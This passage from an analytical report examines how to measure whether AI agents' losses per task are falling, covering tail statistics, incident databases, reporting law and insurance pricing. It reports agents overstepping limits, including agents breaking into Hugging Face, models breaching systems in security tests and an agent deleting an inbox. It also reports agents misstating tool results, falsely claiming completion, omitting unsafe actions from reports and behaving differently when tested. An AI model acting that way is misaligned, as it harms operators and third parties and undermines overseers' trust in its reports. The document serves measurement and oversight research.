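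Suppose earlier generations average an α of 1.2, and 50 severe losses from a new one give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.21. If α typically differs between generations by about 0.1, the pooled estimate for the new generation is 1.25. If it typically differs by 0.3, the pooled estimate is 1.40. Two or three generations are too few to establish the typical difference, so the analyst largely has to assume it. Pooling therefore makes estimates steadier by assuming that the new generation resembles the old ones, which is what the analysis is meant to test.

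Pooling different kinds of event raises a similar problem. Spagat and van Weezel formally rejected "no change" only when they added civil wars to wars between states, and they attribute this result to the larger sample. The larger sample is useful only if the two kinds of war have enough in common.

### Testing dangerous situations on purpose

An evaluator needs far less data if it tests agents mainly in the situations where severe failures happen. Suppose that one task in 1,000 exposes a password that an agent could use to delete a live database, and that the older generation misuses it in 10% of those tasks. If it has no other severe failures, its overall rate of severe failure is one per 10,000 tasks. To detect a fall in misuse from 10% to 5%, the evaluator needs about 430 runs per generation if every task exposes the password, compared with 450,000 ordinary tasks.

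To get back to the rate in normal use, the evaluator multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs in normal use / how often it occurs in the test

Here the weight is 1/1,000. This method, known as importance sampling, is only as accurate as its weights, which have to come from records of real work. Weighting the results of Jha and colleagues' meltdown tests, for example, would require measuring how often the errors they planted occur in real work. The method also assumes that situations the evaluator didn't anticipate cause no harm.

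Software can search for dangerous situations automatically, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it may find cases too rare to matter in practice, or miss dangerous ones by searching in the wrong place. Deliberate testing also can't show whether real losses have shrunk, because the test's designer decides how much each simulated database is worth.

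### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Jones and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic, forecast rare behavior from tests in which it may never have appeared. They start with the probability p that a given query produces the behavior. If a query gets a safe answer 99 times out of 100, a tester who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong, but its p of 1% still shows how close the model is to failing.

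They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest-scoring queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that in the far tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line. With 1,000 test queries, they can measure the riskiest one directly, and they use the line to forecast how risky the riskiest query in 90,000 will be.

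Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler lognormal model. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, although the researchers caution that a model's choices there may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

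An error of up to tenfold is acceptable when warning that a behavior will probably appear after release, but far too large for detecting a halved rate between generations. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries and assume that people will use the model as the testers did, whereas attackers adapt and companies find new uses.

Applying the method to agents would be expensive. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated p directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a particular answer. But an agent can cause the same harm through many sequences of actions, so a tester would probably have to run each task many times. The method also forecasts only how likely a behavior is, not how much harm it does, so it cannot show that severe losses have become smaller.

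### Do models last long enough?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only about four months after GPT-5.2. Whether that is long enough depends on how many tasks the evaluator can observe. The table uses the requirements calculated above and assumes that each generation runs at the stated pace.

| Tasks observed | Time to detect a halved rate | Time to detect a rise in α from 1.2 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 15 months | 9 years |
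| 10 million a year | 17 days | 4 months |
| 1 million a day | 11 hours | 3 days |

A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day will probably replace its agent before it can show either change. A developer that observes a million tasks a day has plenty of time to study losses above $10,000. But with α at 1.2, losses above $1 million are about 250 times rarer, so even this developer would need nearly four months with each generation to show that the rate of these losses had halved, and more than two years to show that α had risen.

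A large developer may therefore have the most trouble finding out what each failure cost. It can log an agent's actions, but the customer pays for the damage and may never report the amount.

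## What do records of real incidents show about severity?

Public databases describe thousands of real AI failures, but none of the four compared here routinely records the size of the resulting loss. They also select incidents differently. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database and editors review them, while the OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from the news and defines an incident more broadly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents and left out the OECD monitor for both of these reasons.

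In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection. They used a language model to pick out reports of AI incidents from hundreds of millions of news items, then grouped reports of the same event with software. This produced 54,386 incidents from 264,776 reports, about two-thirds of them from Chinese-language news.

| Source | What enters it | Who grades severity | Money |
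|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Cases that people submit and editors review | Outside projects, such as MIT's | No standard amount |
| OECD monitor | News coverage that software selects | Software | No standard amount |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Cases from the AI Incident Database | A language model | A grade for financial harm |
| RiskNet | News reports and two public databases | Language models | No amount |

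### RiskNet's power law

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of news reports per incident roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. About 30% of incidents had only one report, while the average was 4.9 and the maximum was 151.

This power law describes press attention, not losses. A fake video of a film star can get wide coverage without causing any financial loss, while an agent that overpays suppliers by $2 million may get no coverage at all. Using 2.53 as the tail index of losses would imply that their mean and variance are both finite, so that the average loss settles fairly quickly, but nothing in RiskNet supports that conclusion.

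The method may also have cut off the tail. The software compared each report with its 150 closest matches on each of two measures, and a report could join a group only if it matched every report already there. The largest group has 151 reports, exactly one more than the search limit, so the limit may have kept the groups for the biggest stories from growing larger.

RiskNet's severity labels are weak evidence of severity too. Its four risk levels come from the EU's AI Act, which ranks uses of AI by how strictly it regulates them. A customer-service chatbot could therefore rate as limited risk even if one of its mistakes cost millions. The model that labeled the full dataset matched the experts' risk level in only 54% of test cases. A language model also extracted a severity label from each report, but Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for those labels.

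### When severe failures are more likely to be reported

Severe failures are usually more newsworthy than mild ones, so public records can omit most failures and greatly overstate the mean severity.

| Cost per failure | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| $1 million | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The 26 reported failures average about $311,000, 28 times the true mean severity of $10,990. Counting only reported failures also makes the failure frequency appear to be 26 per million tasks instead of 1,000.

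The two errors partly cancel when an evaluator multiplies the reported frequency by the reported mean severity. This gives $8.09 per task, about three-quarters of the true $10.99, because the reports include most of the largest losses. The error is much larger if the evaluator takes the frequency from the company's own logs and the mean severity from the public record, which gives an expected loss of $311 per task.

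If the agent stays the same but companies start reporting 5% of the $100 failures instead of 1%, the number of reports rises from 26 to 62 and their average cost falls to about $131,000. Failures then seem to have become more frequent and less severe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar effect in content moderation, where spending more on detection uncovers more violations even if the underlying rate is falling.

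MIT reports that harm from toxic and malicious content in its tracker has become more severe over seven years, with fewer cases graded negligible each year. This may be because the content has become worse or because people have stopped submitting trivial cases.

### Losses that never reach a database

A company may have good reason to hide its worst failures. If only 10% of the $1 million losses in the example became public, the reported losses would average about $57,000 and add up to a tenth of the total. An evaluator who has only the public record can't tell whether it overstates or understates mean severity.

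The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that insurers may record AI losses as cyber, product liability, directors' liability or crime losses, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz adds that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify.

Court records have a different gap. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions with the AI Incident Database. The category for AI safety, failures and limitations makes up 26% of the incidents in the database but has no clear counterpart in the opinions. An incident in which an agent deletes its owner's data would probably belong in that category.

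Databases also tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incident records are skewed toward sudden, alarming and legally visible events. An agent that overcharges each customer by a few cents for two years may never cause such an event, even if the total loss is large.

The largest recent study aimed at insurers contains few business losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes an analysis of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI "barely register". The analysis appears to be RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Robinson, 2026), which examines incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. RAND found that misinformation dominated the incidents and that the lawsuits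 were concentrated on intellectual property.

We can learn little from either finding about what agents cost the companies that use them. Those companies may rarely appear in the data because they lose little, or because their losses stay private. A fake video is public as soon as someone posts it, and a copyright owner sues in open court, but a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier can correct its accounts without telling anyone.

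### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have done harm but did not. The AI Incident Database tracks both harms and near harms, according to The Global Legal Post's *GCs advised to consider AI insurance*. Near misses are useful because they show dangerous behavior before it causes harm, but counting them can greatly change mean severity.

Suppose a database holds 10 failures that cost $50,000 each and 10 near misses that could plausibly have cost up to $1 million each. Mean severity is $50,000 without the near misses. Counting them as zero lowers it to $25,000, and counting them at $1 million each raises it to $525,000.

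When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significant harm. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to list the kinds of harm AI can cause, but an average of such cases would overstate the harm that actually happened.

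### Duplicate reports

The number of incidents depends on how an analyst decides that two reports describe the same event. Zhang and colleagues first tried a looser rule, which grouped reports A and C together if both matched report B. This put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. Their stricter rule splits some incidents into several groups, and it produced 476 groups on a test set with 351 known incidents. If it splits incidents at the same rate throughout RiskNet, the 54,386 groups there represent about 40,000 real incidents.

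The same incident can also appear in more than one database. The PocketOS incident, for example, has entries in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. If severe failures attract more coverage, they probably also get more duplicate entries, which would further raise the apparent mean severity.

### Late discovery

Newer agents can look safer because people have had less time to discover their failures. Suppose half of all incidents come to light within six months, half of the rest in the next six months, and so on. After six months of steady use, a new generation of agents would have only about 28% of its incidents on record. A generation that was used steadily for six months and retired a year ago would have about 82%. If the two failed equally often, the newer one would appear to have about a third as many incidents.

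Late additions can also change the counts for past years. IT-Online gives MIT's totals as 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149, 233 and 362 for the same years from Stanford University's AI Index. Both projects draw on the AI Incident Database, so part of the gap may come from cases submitted after Stanford's count.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist, found that reported incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year across four databases, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and that the figures are not estimates of losses.

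### Grading the 2026 laboratory incidents

In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which their agents reached real systems without permission. The disclosures include some precise counts, few of which measure harm.

From July 11 to 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These numbers measure the agents' activity, but a single agent could in principle have done the same damage. To grade severity, an evaluator needs to know which data the agents read or changed, how many users this affected, and what Hugging Face spent on checking and restoring its systems.

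Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Until then, a database editor could not have reliably linked the attack to OpenAI's agents.

The breaches by Anthropic's models during misconfigured security tests provide a better measure of spread. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software released by one model ran on 15 systems. That figure shows how many systems were actually affected, but it counts a spare test machine the same as a hospital server. The tests dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the first three breaches until July 30, so public records of its models were incomplete in the meantime.

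Another of the year's incidents, in which an agent accessed a Medicare portal, shows why access and harm need separate entries. If the agent saw no patient's records, the incident is close to a near miss. If it read or copied medical records, the recovery time could be a few minutes for the portal but indefinite for the patients, because nobody can undo a leak.

All these incidents would count as severe on a scale based on unauthorized access, but they would have no grade on a dollar scale until somebody published the costs.

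### Ten runs out of 122

Testers avoid some of these reporting problems because they can count the clean runs as well as the failures. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, 10 of 122 runs produced a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

Testers choose the tasks, the systems an agent can reach and the safeguards, and these choices determine how often the agent has an opportunity to do something unsanctioned. The test result therefore doesn't show how often agents misbehave at work. To estimate that rate from it, an evaluator would need records of how often those opportunities arise at work.

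Each affected run produced nearly two of the 19 actions on average, so the actions are also not 19 independent failures. The total counts every action equally, whatever its severity, so it doesn't measure mean severity.

### What the law requires

Current laws on reporting AI incidents mainly cover disasters and a limited group of companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

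The California definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The PocketOS deletion would meet none of these conditions.

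Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property counts as a serious incident, so the EU's definition could include a costly agent failure that California's leaves out. But the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report.

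Data protection law may cover more of agents' ordinary failures than these AI laws do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation usually gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data that puts people at risk, whether an agent or an employee caused it.

*The Watchtower Imperative* attributes severe undercounting of incidents to high legal thresholds and commercial disincentives. Lower thresholds would produce more reports, but not necessarily better evidence on severity. In California, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to state the financial loss or how many tasks the model had run. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, though the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

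### A record that an evaluator could use

A usable record would separate actual harm from possible harm, link failures that share a cause, and show how much work the agent had done. In this invented example, an agent paid some refunds twice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Retried a payment without checking the first attempt; same cause as two earlier incidents |
| Agent and permissions | Model version 4.2; could issue refunds of up to $500 |
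| Exposure | 220,000 refund tasks since this version went live |
| Started, noticed, stopped, recovered | March 3, March 19, March 19, April 2 |
| Reach | 310 customers affected; 40,000 within reach |
| Actual loss | $21,700 overpaid, $9,300 recovered, $4,000 in staff time; $16,400 net |
| Possible loss | $155,000 if all 310 refunds had been at the $500 limit |
| How discovered | Customer complaint |
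| Last updated | June 30; two customers still disputing repayment |

The company should update the loss as bills and repayments arrive, and keep the earlier figures so that readers can see how far off the first estimate was. If it can't price a harm, such as a leak, then instead of entering zero it should record the number of people affected and what the agent exposed.

The company also needs to report its exposure in periods without failures. If companies report figures like the 220,000 tasks only after something goes wrong, the denominator will leave out companies with equally busy agents and no failures, and the failure frequency will look too high.

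## Is expected damage per task falling?

Public data can't yet show whether expected damage per task is falling. To measure that, an evaluator needs the losses, the number of tasks that produced them, and a mix of tasks that is stable or can be adjusted for. Researchers have started to count how often successive models misbehave on the same work. Several of those counts are falling, but they don't include the size of the losses.

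### Tasks, hours, value or authority

The choice of denominator can reverse the answer. If damage per task doubles while tasks become four times longer, damage per hour halves.

In a hypothetical comparison, an older agent loses $1 per task on average. Its tasks take one hour and involve $1,000 each, and it works without human approval on 10% of them. A newer agent loses $2 per task on average. Its tasks take four hours and involve $10,000 each, and it works without approval on 50% of them. All losses come from tasks done without approval.

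| Loss per | Older agent | Newer agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | $1.00 | $2.00 | Doubles |
| Hour of work | $1.00 | $0.50 | Halves |
| $1,000 handled | $1.00 | $0.20 | Falls 80% |
| Task without approval | $10.00 | $4.00 | Falls 60% |

A company choosing an agent to handle its refunds needs the loss per task, measured on the same refunds for each agent. Loss per hour is more useful if the newer agent does in one task what the older one did in four. The hours should be the time a skilled person would need to do the work. If the evaluator used the agent's running time, an agent that did the same work twice as fast, with the same losses, would look twice as harmful.

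Tasks may be getting longer quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If typical tasks grew at that pace, damage per task could rise eightfold in a year even if damage per hour stayed the same. However, companies may give their agents much shorter tasks than the longest ones they can complete.

Value handled is a sensible denominator for payments, but it can understate the risk, because an agent that pays a $50 invoice may hold a password to the whole accounts system. The agent's authority is a better measure of that risk but has no natural unit. Anthropic has tried counting decisions in coding sessions, and found that people make about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. However, this count gives naming a file the same weight as deleting a database.

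Users are also giving agents more freedom. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in its coding tool, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Experienced users were more likely to let it run without approving each action. Any rise in damage per session over those months could have come from a less careful agent or from less supervision by users.

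### When the mix of tasks changes

Loss per task can rise even when a newer agent does less damage on every kind of task, because companies give it harder work. In this invented example, the newer agent halves the loss on both routine and complex tasks.

| | Older agent: share of tasks | Older agent: loss per task | Newer agent: share of tasks | Newer agent: loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | $1.00 | 50% | $0.50 |
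| Complex | 10% | $20.00 | 50% | $10.00 |
| All tasks | 100% | $2.90 | 100% | $5.25 |

To adjust for the change, the evaluator multiplies the newer agent's loss on each kind of task by that kind's share of the older agent's work:

adjusted loss = 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $10 = $1.45

Agents now do $5.25 of damage per task before adjustment, and the adjusted figure of $1.45 shows that the agent itself has improved. But the adjustment leaves out any task the older agent never did, and the newer agent's largest losses could come from those tasks.

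### Incidents per unit of use

In an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) made the best-known attempt to measure a trend. They looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, combining public data for 2023 to 2025 into an index of incidents and an index of usage, each set to 1 in 2023.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
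| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices received under EU law, and child-safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI (173 in the three years) | Tokens, the pieces of text that models process |
| | Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 19.6%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

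Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and the result ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. They also removed every possible pair of series, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 recalculations. In the remaining one, the incident index contained only the two companies' own disclosures, with almost no data for 2023, and the index rose to 145.8.

These tests show that the decline doesn't depend on any one series. They can't detect a bias that several series share, such as reporting that lags behind usage. The exact size of the decline is also doubtful. Trout and colleagues describe the indices as simple averages and report that removing the AI Incident Database raises one from 3.77 to 5.94. But removing one of four series can raise a simple average of 3.77 to at most 5.03, or 5.66 if only three series had data. The gaps in the 2023 data may explain the discrepancy.

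Narrower comparisons give very different declines. Cases in the AI Incident Database per dollar of companies' spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation series per ChatGPT message fell to 87.5% of its 2024 level in 2025. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some improvement, but this ratio gives little support for an 80% fall.

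Neither index is suited to evaluating agents. Most incidents in the incident series involve harmful content, misuse by people or legal disputes, and the series mixes actual harm with harm that a company prevented. The usage index counts tokens, not tasks. If a newer agent used ten times as many tokens per task and failed just as often per task, incidents per token would fall by 90%.

Trout and colleagues warn that the decline does not show the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses. Even if the 80% figure is right, damage per unit of use fell only if mean severity rose less than about fivefold (1 / 0.196 ≈ 5.1). With OpenAI's ratio of 87.5%, a 14% rise in mean severity would cancel the improvement.

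### Are the tails thickening?

In the same report, Trout and colleagues also make a case for pessimism, arguing that the most an incident can cost appears to be rising. They start with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. By 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026, they cite a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits, which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite the ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

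A larger worst loss is to be expected when usage grows, even if the loss distribution never changes. If all incidents come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the largest falls in a given year is therefore that year's share of all incidents. With MIT's counts of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025:

chance that 2025 has the largest loss = 453 / 939 ≈ 48%

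chance that the largest loss rises in both 2024 and 2025 = 453 / 939 × 307 / 486 ≈ 30%

Two record years in a row would therefore be weak evidence of a thicker tail.

The largest loss can grow even as agents become safer. Under a Pareto law, the typical largest of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). In an invented example, the minimum loss is $1,000 and α is 1.2. If the failure rate per task falls by 80% but usage grows twentyfold, there are four times as many failures, and the typical largest loss becomes about 3.2 times as large.

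| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 20 million |
| Failures | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Mean severity | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| Typical largest loss | $430,000 | $1.4 million |
| Expected total loss | $6 million | $24 million |

Newspapers would report a record loss in the second year, and total damage would be four times as high, but each task would be much safer. An analyst can remove the effect of growth by drawing equal numbers of incidents at random from each year and comparing the largest losses, or by comparing the share of incidents that cost more than a fixed amount.

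The examples in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* can't support either test. Trout and colleagues chose striking cases, and they don't claim that the $1,000 refund was the most expensive AI failure of 2022. If the examples were the largest losses of their years, more incidents alone would be a poor explanation for the increase. With α at 1.2, going from that refund to $10 million in lost contracts would take about 63,000 times as many incidents. The later figures are also allegations and possible settlements, not audited losses, and the Mythos example shows a model's capabilities rather than an actual loss. Several examples involve chatbots or search results instead of agents.

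Trout and colleagues argue more convincingly from how companies use AI. As agents take on more consequential work, a single mistake can destroy something more valuable. Three providers also account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of companies. Both make a thicker tail plausible, but Trout and colleagues are making a forecast, not reporting a measured change, when they say the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest risks.

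Some of the report's authors have a commercial interest in its findings. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the incident-to-usage ratio. The company certifies and insures AI agents, as Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Other authors work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. A company that insures agents benefits if customers think agents are safe enough to insure but dangerous enough to need insurance, and the two findings together support that view. However, the report's appendix describes the ratio's weaknesses in detail.

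### Newer models on the same work

Developers can separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask it to do by having a newer model write the next reply in earlier conversations, so that the requests stay the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in normal use.

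The table compares GPT-5.2 with its successor, GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Type of misbehavior | Normal use: GPT-5.2 | Normal use: GPT-5.4 | Simulation: GPT-5.2 | Simulation: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 14.3 | 25.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 100.3 | 92.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 15.9 |

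Harassment and sexual content became more common in normal use but slightly less common in the simulation. People may have started making different requests, or the simulation may have differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues found that such differences caused most of their largest errors.

One kind of misbehavior that matters for agents, misstating or inventing tool results, rose from 65 cases per 100,000 replies in normal use with GPT-5.2 to about 207 with GPT-5.4. The simulation, which used conversations from GPT-5.2's time, had predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, so new kinds of request probably don't explain the rise. False claims to have completed a task barely changed, going from 256 to 259 per 100,000.

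For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI sometimes changed a model's instructions while it was in use. An analyst who compared one week of each model could easily mistake this variation for progress.

These data come from consumer chats. They exclude business accounts and coding agents, and they don't show what any failure cost.

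Coding agents provide more relevant evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison controls for the mix of tasks and focuses on the more serious behavior. But the expected damage from that behavior would fall only if the average harm per case less than doubled, and OpenAI's flags do not measure harm in money.

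Astra may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the testing organization Apollo warned that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra was more aware of being tested. Simulations built from real work may reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests.

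Independent researchers have also found improvement between successive models. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compares them on the same coding tasks, run through the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.6 was compromised at least once in 403 of 719 combinations of task and software, and Opus 4.8 in 183. For two versions of Qwen, the number fell from 698 to 393 of 812. Among the combinations that compromised both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of compromised runs fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%. The comparisons include only tasks that both models in a pair could do, so they exclude those that only the newer model could do.

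*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) instead recreates ten real destructive accidents using two current products, Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6). In nine of them, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. When the Replit deletion was recreated, both asked for permission before acting. In the tenth accident, both repeated the original file deletion in every session. Neither detected hazards that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder file with the right checksum (a number used to verify a file's contents).

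Tests based on past accidents favor new agents, because developers can fix well-known failures. Even without that advantage, 27 harmless sessions would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%. However, Jha and colleagues found that five kinds of unsafe behavior became more common in more capable models. There is fairly good evidence that some newer coding agents misbehave less often on the same work, but no comparable evidence about the average damage from the remaining failures.

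### A study that could answer the question

A study could measure expected damage per task directly by running two generations of an agent on the same real work. A group of companies would use both generations in a few fixed roles, such as issuing refunds, paying suppliers and maintaining software. Each role would keep the same permissions, spending limits and backups throughout, so that the effect of a new safeguard wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

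The companies would run both generations at the same time and randomly assign tasks to them within groups of similar difficulty and value. A before-and-after comparison is risky. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose scores changed between batches of work even though nobody had released a new version. Possible causes included an unrecorded change and a supplier's update to a model that kept the same name. The companies should therefore record model versions and every change to the agents' instructions and tools.

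They would also need full logs, because Jha and colleagues found that agents often leave unsafe actions out of their own reports. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li discusses an agent called OpenClaw that deleted a Meta director's inbox. Li notes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

Auditors who don't know which generation did each task would then work out the losses from bills, refunds and staff time. They could check every high-value task and a random 1% of the rest, counting each loss in that sample 100 times. They need to include tasks that seemed to go well, because an undetected loss would otherwise count as zero. They should wait perhaps six months before finalizing the totals, and keep a separate record of harms they can't price, such as leaked medical records.

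The main result would be the loss per task in each role, with every loss capped at, say, $100,000. If 2% of the older agent's tasks failed and losses followed the Pareto law used above, the capped losses from about 15,000 tasks per generation would be enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. The researchers would report losses above the cap separately, since it would take far more tasks to show that those had become rarer. They would also publish losses per hour, per dollar handled and per task done without approval, and an average across all roles based on a fixed mix of tasks.

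The researchers could learn about the rarest failures by rerunning logged tasks in a sandbox, where deleting a database does no real harm. Williams and colleagues have shown that realistic copies are possible for coding work. They gave a simulator the original code and records of past tool results, and a model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones. The researchers would need to run each task several times, because *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that an agent can do damage in one run of a task and none in the next. They should also record how much damage each run does. That study based severity on which tool the agent misused, so corrupting one row of a database counted the same as corrupting a million.

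Companies may be reluctant to cooperate with the study, because developers would have to keep an old model available after releasing its replacement, and their customers would have to let outsiders see their losses. Tasks that only the newer agent can do should form a separate group. Losses on those tasks can't show whether the agent has improved, but they still belong in the total, because the agent may do the most damage on the hardest new work.

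## How can an insurer price the errors of an AI agent?

An insurer that covers AI agents can't wait for such a study, because it has to set a premium, the price a client pays for cover, before anyone knows what losses the client's agent will cause. Actuaries, who calculate premiums, usually use a frequency-severity model, which estimates the number of claims and the size of each claim separately, then combines the two. They count claims instead of failures because clients claim only for losses that the policy covers and that are worth the paperwork.

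### From claims to a premium

If the size of claims doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected cost of a year's claims is:

pure premium = expected number of claims × expected payment per claim

The simplest model for the number of claims is the Poisson distribution, which applies when claims arrive independently at a constant average rate. If λ is the expected number in a year, the probability of exactly k claims is:

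P(N = k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

In this invented example, a retailer's agent handles 200,000 tasks a year and the insurer expects one claim per 100,000 tasks, so λ is 2. Claims may also cluster, for instance when a faulty update causes several in a week, or when some clients supervise their agents less closely than the insurer realizes. Actuaries then often use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is larger than its mean μ:

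variance = μ + μ²/r

A smaller r means more clustering.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of no claims | 14% | 33% |
| Chance of five or more claims | 5% | 13% |

If the average payment is $15,900, the pure premium is $31,800 in both columns. But an insurer that ignored clustering would underestimate the chance of a bad year by more than half.

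The insurer also has to pay its staff and allow for the possibility that its estimates are too low. Suppose it adds 20% for uncertainty, which gives $38,160, and expenses and profit take 30% of the final price:

premium = $38,160 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ $54,500

The retailer's yearly claims have a standard deviation of about $115,000, more than three times the pure premium, so the insurer could easily lose money on this client. For 1,000 similar clients with independent claims, the standard deviation of the total is only about 11% of its expected value.

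### How a limit makes a heavy tail priceable

The $15,900 comes from a policy that pays at most $1 million per claim. The retailer's losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index α of 0.8, so their mean is infinite and no premium would be high enough for unlimited cover. The value of α is invented, but it is close to the 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues estimated for cyber events measured by number of victims.

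With a limit L, the insurer pays the loss or L, whichever is smaller. The expected payment is the area under the Pareto curve up to L, which is always finite:

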